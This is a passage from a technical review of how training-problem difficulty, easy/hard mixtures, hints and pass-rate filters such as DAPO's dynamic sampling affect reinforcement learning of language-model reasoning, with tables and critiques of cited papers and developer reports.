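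These results are weaker evidence about mixtures than they may seem. Each model was trained on only one level, and a level could be very small (about 130 questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems). The levels also don't correspond closely to chain length. The correlation between difficulty and the number of reasoning steps was 0.49 in GSM8K but −0.08 in MATH, so an "easy" MATH question often takes as many steps as a hard one. Kordi and colleagues also cite conflicting studies. Hase and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained on easy data did almost as well on hard questions as models trained on hard data, while Pikus, Tiwari and Ye found in 2025 that GRPO worked best on the hardest examples.

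In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) varied the number of steps in the training problems. They trained small transformers to transform strings of letters, with steps such as moving every letter 13 places along the alphabet or moving the first letter to the end. The training data mixed problems with different numbers of steps and included the result of every step. With the total amount of data fixed, a larger share of one-step problems improved one-step accuracy and reduced two-step accuracy. Models trained only on one-step problems or only on two-step problems did well on that kind and failed on the other.

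The written steps in this experiment already provide a signal for each operation, so the gradient hasn't vanished and one-step problems can't help by restoring it. They only take the place of two-step problems. The experiment therefore measures the harm easy examples do when they can't provide their main benefit.

Zhao and colleagues support their view with an upper bound on test error that rises with the mismatch between training and test data. If the test contains only two-step problems and a share p of the training problems have one step, the mismatch term is 2p times the largest possible loss. Once half of the training problems have one step, the bound guarantees only that the loss won't exceed its maximum. Like the standard bounds discussed earlier, it doesn't show that a mismatch must do harm.

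### Why the results differ

In most of the successful experiments, one procedure solves both the easy and the hard problems. The star graphs that didn't help show how much this matters, since they belonged to the same task but required only part of the search. Problems in a general mathematics collection probably have even less in common, so learning to solve an easy geometry problem may not help at all with a hard one in number theory. The comparison of related and unrelated easy problems by Qu and colleagues also supports this.

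It is hard to judge in advance which problems share a procedure. One of Chen and colleagues' unlearnable problems asks for a number x such that x(x + 1)(x + 2)(x + 3) + 1 = 379². One variant, written by GPT-5, only changes the letter and replaces 379 with 991. A person would see these as the same exercise, but the cosine similarity between the gradient for the original and those for its variants was only 0.30. Similar wording is therefore weak evidence of a shared skill. Comparing gradients is more direct, but it requires correct answers to the hard problems, which the trainer doesn't have.

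A similarity of 0.30 is also low but still positive, which suggests that these problems get too little help from the others. Ray interference instead requires active conflict. Removing the easy problems could reduce such a conflict, but it would do nothing for a hard problem that they never affected.

The starting success rate matters too. Training on the large star graphs alone never produced a reward, so adding easy graphs could not disrupt any progress. The model had failed 128 times on every problem in Qu and colleagues' hard set, but its average success rate measured before training was 0.57%. At that rate, a model has a 48% chance of failing 128 times in a row, and about one group of eight rollouts in 22 contains a success. Training on the hard problems alone could therefore make progress, and it raised the success rate to 13.6%.

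But easier examples can help even when the model occasionally solves the hard problems without them. This happened with Ran-Milo and colleagues' word problems and Motwani and colleagues' chained problems. With the chained problems, training on the same chain lengths helped when they were introduced in stages but did harm when they were mixed uniformly, so whether the problems share a procedure can't fully explain the results there.

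Qu and colleagues also left a large gap in difficulty. The model solved the easy problems about 30% of the time and the hard ones less than 1%. An even easier set, with a 60% success rate, did more harm. This agrees with Kordi and colleagues' finding that transfer weakens with distance, and with the long delays that *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* predicts when difficulty levels are far apart. But no run included problems chosen to be of intermediate difficulty, so the effect of the gap in these mixtures is still a guess.

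Longer training might have changed the outcome. Qu and colleagues list 1,000 updates for their runs. The theory of ray interference predicts a delay, and in Schaul and colleagues' example, a learner that follows the gradient eventually masters both situations. The theory of large gaps also predicts that reward will stay flat and then rise suddenly, so a plateau at 1,000 updates is compatible with both theories. The best-share calculation for mixtures also suggests that four easy problems for every hard one could slow training considerably, even without interference.

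More updates may not teach the model to solve the hard problems, however. When Chen and colleagues trained for longer, the reward on some unlearnable problems rose sharply, but performance on the validation problems fell. The model had probably begun to memorise answers. Testing whether easy problems delay learning or prevent it would require longer runs and new test problems as difficult as those in the hard training set.

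### Making the hard problem easier for a time

Qu and colleagues' remedy, privileged on-policy exploration (POPE), gives the model the beginning of a solution. For each hard problem, they take a solution written by a person or another reliable source, try beginnings of different lengths, and keep the shortest one from which the base model reaches the right answer at least once. If none works, they use a randomly chosen beginning that is less than a quarter of the solution. The model then trains on equal numbers of hard problems with and without this help. It writes the rest of the solution itself and is never trained to imitate the part it was given.

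The table compares runs with and without these hints. All tests are on the hard problems without hints.

| Training problems | One attempt, no hints in training | One attempt, hints in training | Within 16 attempts, no hints | Within 16 attempts, hints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 256 hard | 13.6% | 15.5% | 32.9% | 42.5% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2% | 14.3% | 23.8% | 38.9% |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 14.0% | 25.1% | 36.4% |

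With hints, adding 1,000 easy problems hardly reduced the success rate on a single attempt. This combination also gave the best competition results, 62.0% on AIME and 40.5% on HMMT. Easy problems therefore seem to do more harm when the signal from the hard ones is weak. The expression for the change in reward on hard problems suggests that hints limit this harm by strengthening the gradient from those problems.

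Qu and colleagues argue that practice with hints helps a model solve problems without them because the hint lets it learn how to finish from a promising position. The model then only has to reach a similar position by itself, which is easier if it often goes back over earlier steps while reasoning. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or refer to any part of the hint. As they had predicted, it became better at solving problems with hints but worse at solving them without.

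Training the model to imitate the same solutions worked much worse. After supervised training on full solutions, the model solved only 2.0% of the hard problems on a single attempt, and its AIME score fell from 48.1% to 33.9%. Qu and colleagues think the human solutions were too different from the model's own way of reasoning.

Other methods change the hint or the problem. Qu and colleagues describe several, including *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (NuRL, 2025), that give the model subgoals, plans or general ideas drawn from a solution. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) rewrites hard problems as simpler variants. Up to 18.9% of its hard problems became solvable during training, compared with the 1% to 4% it cites for earlier methods. Figures from different papers may not be directly comparable.

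These methods require more than adding easy problems does. A mixture needs only problems whose answers a program can check. POPE needs at least part of a correct solution to every hard problem, and a model that follows instructions well enough to continue someone else's argument. Qu and colleagues expect POPE to fall short when the model lacks the knowledge a problem requires. Splitting a problem into parts needs a person or a stronger model to find the right parts, and Chen and colleagues' subproblems show that a model can learn every part and still fail to put them together.

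## What developers report about difficulty in large training runs

Developers of large models choose from tens or hundreds of thousands of problems, and nobody has counted how many steps each one takes. They instead measure difficulty by the pass rate, the share of a model's own attempts that are right. A low pass rate may mean that the problem requires a long chain of reasoning, but it may also mean that the model lacks a fact it needs or that the answer key is wrong. Many developers then train mainly on problems that the model solves only some of the time.

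### The p(1 − p) rule

If a model solves a problem with probability p, its reward has variance p(1 − p). The variance is zero when the model always fails or always succeeds, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when it succeeds half the time. A GRPO group of G rollouts gives no signal if all of them fail or all succeed, which happens with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Success rate p | Variance | No signal, G = 8 | No signal, G = 16 | No signal, G = 32 |
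| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 92% | 85% | 72% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 43% | 19% | 3% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.8% | 0.003% | almost 0% |

Success rates of 90% and 99% give the same figures as 10% and 1%.

Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability*, call p(1 − p) the learnability of a problem and connect it to progress in training. One small update raises the average reward by about the learning rate times the square of the gradient's size. The gradient can't exceed the standard deviation of the reward times that of the rollouts' scores, so, approximately,

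improvement from one update ≤ learning rate × p(1 − p) × mean squared size of the score

This is only an upper bound, and the gradient can be far below it. Far from the end of the two-chain task, the model succeeds half the time by guessing, so learnability is at its maximum while the gradient is almost zero. Foster and colleagues give the example of asking a model how a coin has just landed. A filter based on learnability would rank such questions highest.

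The rule also fits standard GRPO less well than it fits simpler methods. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a group with one success in sixteen gets as much total weight as a group with eight. A group's weight then depends mostly on whether it contains both successes and failures. Measurements in *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) look more like this pattern than like p(1 − p), although the paper describes their shape as p(1 − p). Problems that the model had solved one to six times in eight improved by 16 to 18 percentage points by the next visit, while those at the two ends of the scale improved by 5 and 2 points. Between one success in eight and four in eight, p(1 − p) more than doubles, but the gains hardly changed.

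Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, also give a lower bound, but it doesn't hold as stated. Let β be the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. They claim that the KL divergence between the starting model and the best model under that penalty is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²). At p = 0.5 and β = 1, the KL divergence is 0.120, below the claimed minimum of 0.125. The formula is a good approximation when β is large, but at β = 0.1 the KL divergence is greatest for problems with a success rate of about 10%. The case for aiming for a success rate of one half therefore rests on the upper bound and on experiments.

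### Dynamic sampling

The best-known filter is dynamic sampling, which comes from *DAPO* (2025), a training system by ByteDance and Tsinghua University. DAPO samples 16 answers to each problem, discards the problem if all 16 are right or all are wrong, and draws new problems until the batch is full. The discarded problems would have contributed nothing, so the benefit comes from their replacements, which keep the number of useful problems in each update constant. Without replacements, that number shrinks as the model masters more of the training set.

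*DAPO* started from the base model Qwen2.5-32B and added changes to GRPO one at a time in a fixed order. The first four raised the score on the 2024 AIME from 30% to 42%, and the fifth, dynamic sampling, raised it to 50%. The eight-point gain is therefore the effect of adding dynamic sampling to the other four changes, not its effect alone. The extra sampling hardly affected total training time, because each step has to wait for the longest answers anyway and the model needed fewer steps.

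Dynamic sampling has added more time to other developers' runs. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a run in which programs marked answers to 30% of the problems right or wrong and a judge model scored answers to the rest. Dynamic sampling discarded 35% to 49% of the groups of answers marked by programs and none of the judged ones. Each step took 2.27 times as long as in a run with only judged problems, the share of judged problems rose from the intended 70% to roughly 80%, and the developers stopped the run after thirty steps. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026) avoids the extra sampling by filling the batch with repeats of problems it has already kept, starting with those that have the highest pass rates, which makes the batch easier than the collection it came from. *Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) instead uses earlier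 results to predict which problems the model will solve in only some of its attempts, and such problems made up about 90% of its batches in many tasks.

An average pass rate does not reliably predict how many groups a filter will discard. If a model solves half of the problems 99% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, its average is 50%, for which the formula gives less than 1% dead groups of eight, but the real figure is 92%. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found that about 65% of groups carried no signal in practice, compared with the 9% to 10% that the average reward implied. Differences in difficulty between problems probably explain much of this gap, though correlated marking errors may also contribute. For the same reason, *Goldilocks RL* (2026) trains its selection model to predict how much the rewards will vary, not the average success rate.

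#### Narrower bands

Bae and colleagues tested stricter filters on a three-billion-parameter model with 16 rollouts per problem, replacing every discarded group. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests.

| Share of right answers in the groups kept | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Any (no filter) | 26.3% |
| Above 0 | 24.9% |
| Below 1 | 24.2% |
| Above 0 and below 1 | 27.3% |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 29.8% |
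| 0.3 to 0.7 | 30.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 29.9% |

With a seven-billion-parameter model, the 0.3 to 0.7 band raised the average from 39.6% to 41.8%, while dropping only the unanimous groups gave 39.9%.

All six filters that cut off only one end did worse than no filter, including those not shown in the table. Removing both extremes helps, and there is no obvious reason why removing only the complete failures should do harm, so differences of a point or two may be noise. A single AIME question moves the five-test average by two thirds of a point. The gain of nearly four points from the middle bands is more convincing, but the table doesn't show which of these bands is best.

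The narrowest band also requires extra sampling. It keeps only groups with seven, eight or nine right answers out of 16, and even a problem that the model solves exactly half the time produces such a group only 55% of the time. With this band, the model passed the best result of unfiltered GRPO in less than half as many updates, but the sampling needed to fill the batches could make the whole run longer.

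Foster and colleagues rank problems by learnability instead of setting limits. The model makes eight attempts at each problem in a pool, usually four times the size of the batch, and then trains on the highest-ranked problems. Across three training algorithms and three datasets, this matched the best accuracy of ordinary training in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer steps and raised final accuracy by 1.6 to 2.7 points. The extra sampling makes each step slower. With PPO, a step took 280 seconds instead of 220, so training with 2.5 times fewer steps takes about half the time.

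On the MATH dataset, the method chose problems whose reference solutions had few steps at first and more steps later, although it never used those solutions. Selecting by pass rate thus produced a curriculum that roughly followed chain length. The method helped little with a model that had already gone through heavy reinforcement learning, even though that model still solved many problems on some attempts but not others.

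#### When filtering helps

*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) compared settings where a difficulty filter helped with settings where it didn't. The filter helped two small models whose candidate problems had an average predicted success rate of about 40%. It moved their training towards easier problems and reduced the share of groups with no right answer, in one case from 36% to 24%. In three settings with averages between 54% and 70%, the filter mainly removed groups with no wrong answer, which moved training towards harder problems, and it did not help. A later setting with an average below 50% showed no significant gain, so the pattern isn't reliable, but it fits the idea that a filter helps most when it shifts a collection that is too hard towards easier problems.

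*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that after accuracy peaked at around step 75, training with dynamic sampling improved less than training without it. Its explanation is that the filter may remove all the right answers to a question and leave only bad ones to compare. DAPO drops whole groups of answers, so this would not explain a failure of dynamic sampling as DAPO describes it.

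### Rules in recent reports

Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives 20% to 80% as a common range for filtering before training starts, and lists Phi-4, INTELLECT-2 and Skywork OR-1 among the models whose developers used some form of this filtering. Newer reports vary more, including *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) from NVIDIA, *GLM-5* (2026) from Zhipu AI, and several on models for science and mathematics: *Logics-STEM* (2026), *P1-VL* (2026), *S1-VL* (2026) and *Aryabhata 2* (2026).

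| Report | Problems used in reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- |
| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | All except those the starting model always solves, moving from high to low pass rates |
| *GLM-5* | In mathematics and science, those an earlier model solves rarely or never but stronger models can solve |
| *Logics-STEM* | Those with an average score between 0.1 and 0.95 in the current group |
| *P1-VL* | At first those with a pass rate of up to 0.7, then a lower limit |
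| *S1-VL* | Those with a pass rate below 0.4 in ten attempts |
| *Aryabhata 2* | Mainly those solved one to three times in four attempts; never-solved ones in the third phase |

Most of these rules favour harder problems than the p(1 − p) rule does. One likely reason is that developers often measure pass rates before training, and the rates then rise. A problem that starts at 10% may reach 50% midway through the run, while one that starts at 70% soon becomes too easy to be useful. Large groups also make hard problems more usable. GLM-5 was trained with groups of 32, and at that size a problem with a 5% pass rate gives a group with both correct and incorrect answers 81% of the time.

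Difficulty measurements taken before training can also be imprecise. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time has a 41% chance of failing all four attempts, the number used in *Aryabhata 2*. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), on a model from the Korean company NAVER, found that filtering during training brought substantial benefits even after filtering beforehand.

A developer's report shows which methods its engineers thought worth using, but it is much weaker evidence that a rule for choosing problems works. A new model usually has new data, a new starting point and several changes to the algorithm, and few reports include a run in which only the choice of problems differs. In *Logics-STEM*, for example, training without the difficulty filter collapsed early, but the same run also lacked a filter for overlong answers, so the absence of either filter could be responsible.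 *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists difficulty calibration among the steps in preparing its training data and attributes essentially all of its gains to better data and environments, citing their scale, diversity and verifiability. It doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* does compare its schedule with a control run. In each subject area, the pass rates of the chosen problems follow a bell curve whose centre falls steadily during training, much like the fading schedules described earlier. The control run sampled problems at random, starting from the same intermediate model and keeping the same proportions of subjects. With the schedule, the model learned steadily across subjects, while random sampling favoured the easier tasks and kept the model from learning the harder ones effectively. This resembles the plateau that Qu and colleagues found when they mixed easy and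 hard problems. NVIDIA used the same approach for a larger model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

### Problems the model never solves

Dropping a problem that the model always fails saves computing time, but the model learns nothing from it. With dynamic sampling, the problem can come up again on a later pass through the data, when the model may have improved. But *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that a fixed group size makes hard problems very likely to be discarded each time. At a success rate of 1%, a group of 16 contains a right answer only 15% of the time. Reinforce-Ada therefore gives harder problems more rollouts. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) proposes giving more weight to the rare right answers.

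Developers also have good reason to distrust problems that no attempt solves. In *LongZero* (2026), a model writes its own questions about long documents. The questions it always failed were often defective, for instance because two documents gave conflicting values. *Tmax* (2026), on agents that work in a computer terminal, skips unsolved tasks during training but keeps them in its published dataset, since they may just be too hard for its nine-billion-parameter model. For GLM-5, Zhipu AI used stronger models to check that the hard problems could be solved.

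Some developers plan to return to problems that were too hard at first. *Aryabhata 2* saves problems for its third phase if four attempts produced no right answer. NVIDIA never excluded such problems when training Nemotron 3 Nano. Once progress had stopped, it measured all pass rates again with the best model so far and built a new schedule from the results. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes three rounds of training, each starting with a new measurement of what the model can solve. Once the model has largely mastered the easier problems, training moves to those at or beyond its limit.

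*GLM-4.5* (2025) reports the most direct test. Zhipu AI trained a small experimental model on problems of moderate difficulty, then switched to problems with no right answer in eight attempts but at least one in 512. The model's score on the 2024 AIME kept rising, while a control run that stayed with moderate problems levelled off. The second stage used only problems with verified answers, and probably not all of them were extremely hard, since a model that solves a problem 10% of the time fails all eight attempts 43% of the time. The comparison still supports bringing hard problems back once the model has learned from easier ones.

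A model may need outside help with problems it never solves, but *What Outcome RL Buys* suggests a limit to what such help can teach. The paper's base model solved only 24% of a set of hard training problems within 64 attempts. A teacher's solutions raised the success rate from 12% to 59% on the problems they covered, but did not raise it on similar problems. The habit of finishing an answer, which was rewarded on every training problem, did carry over from one problem to another.
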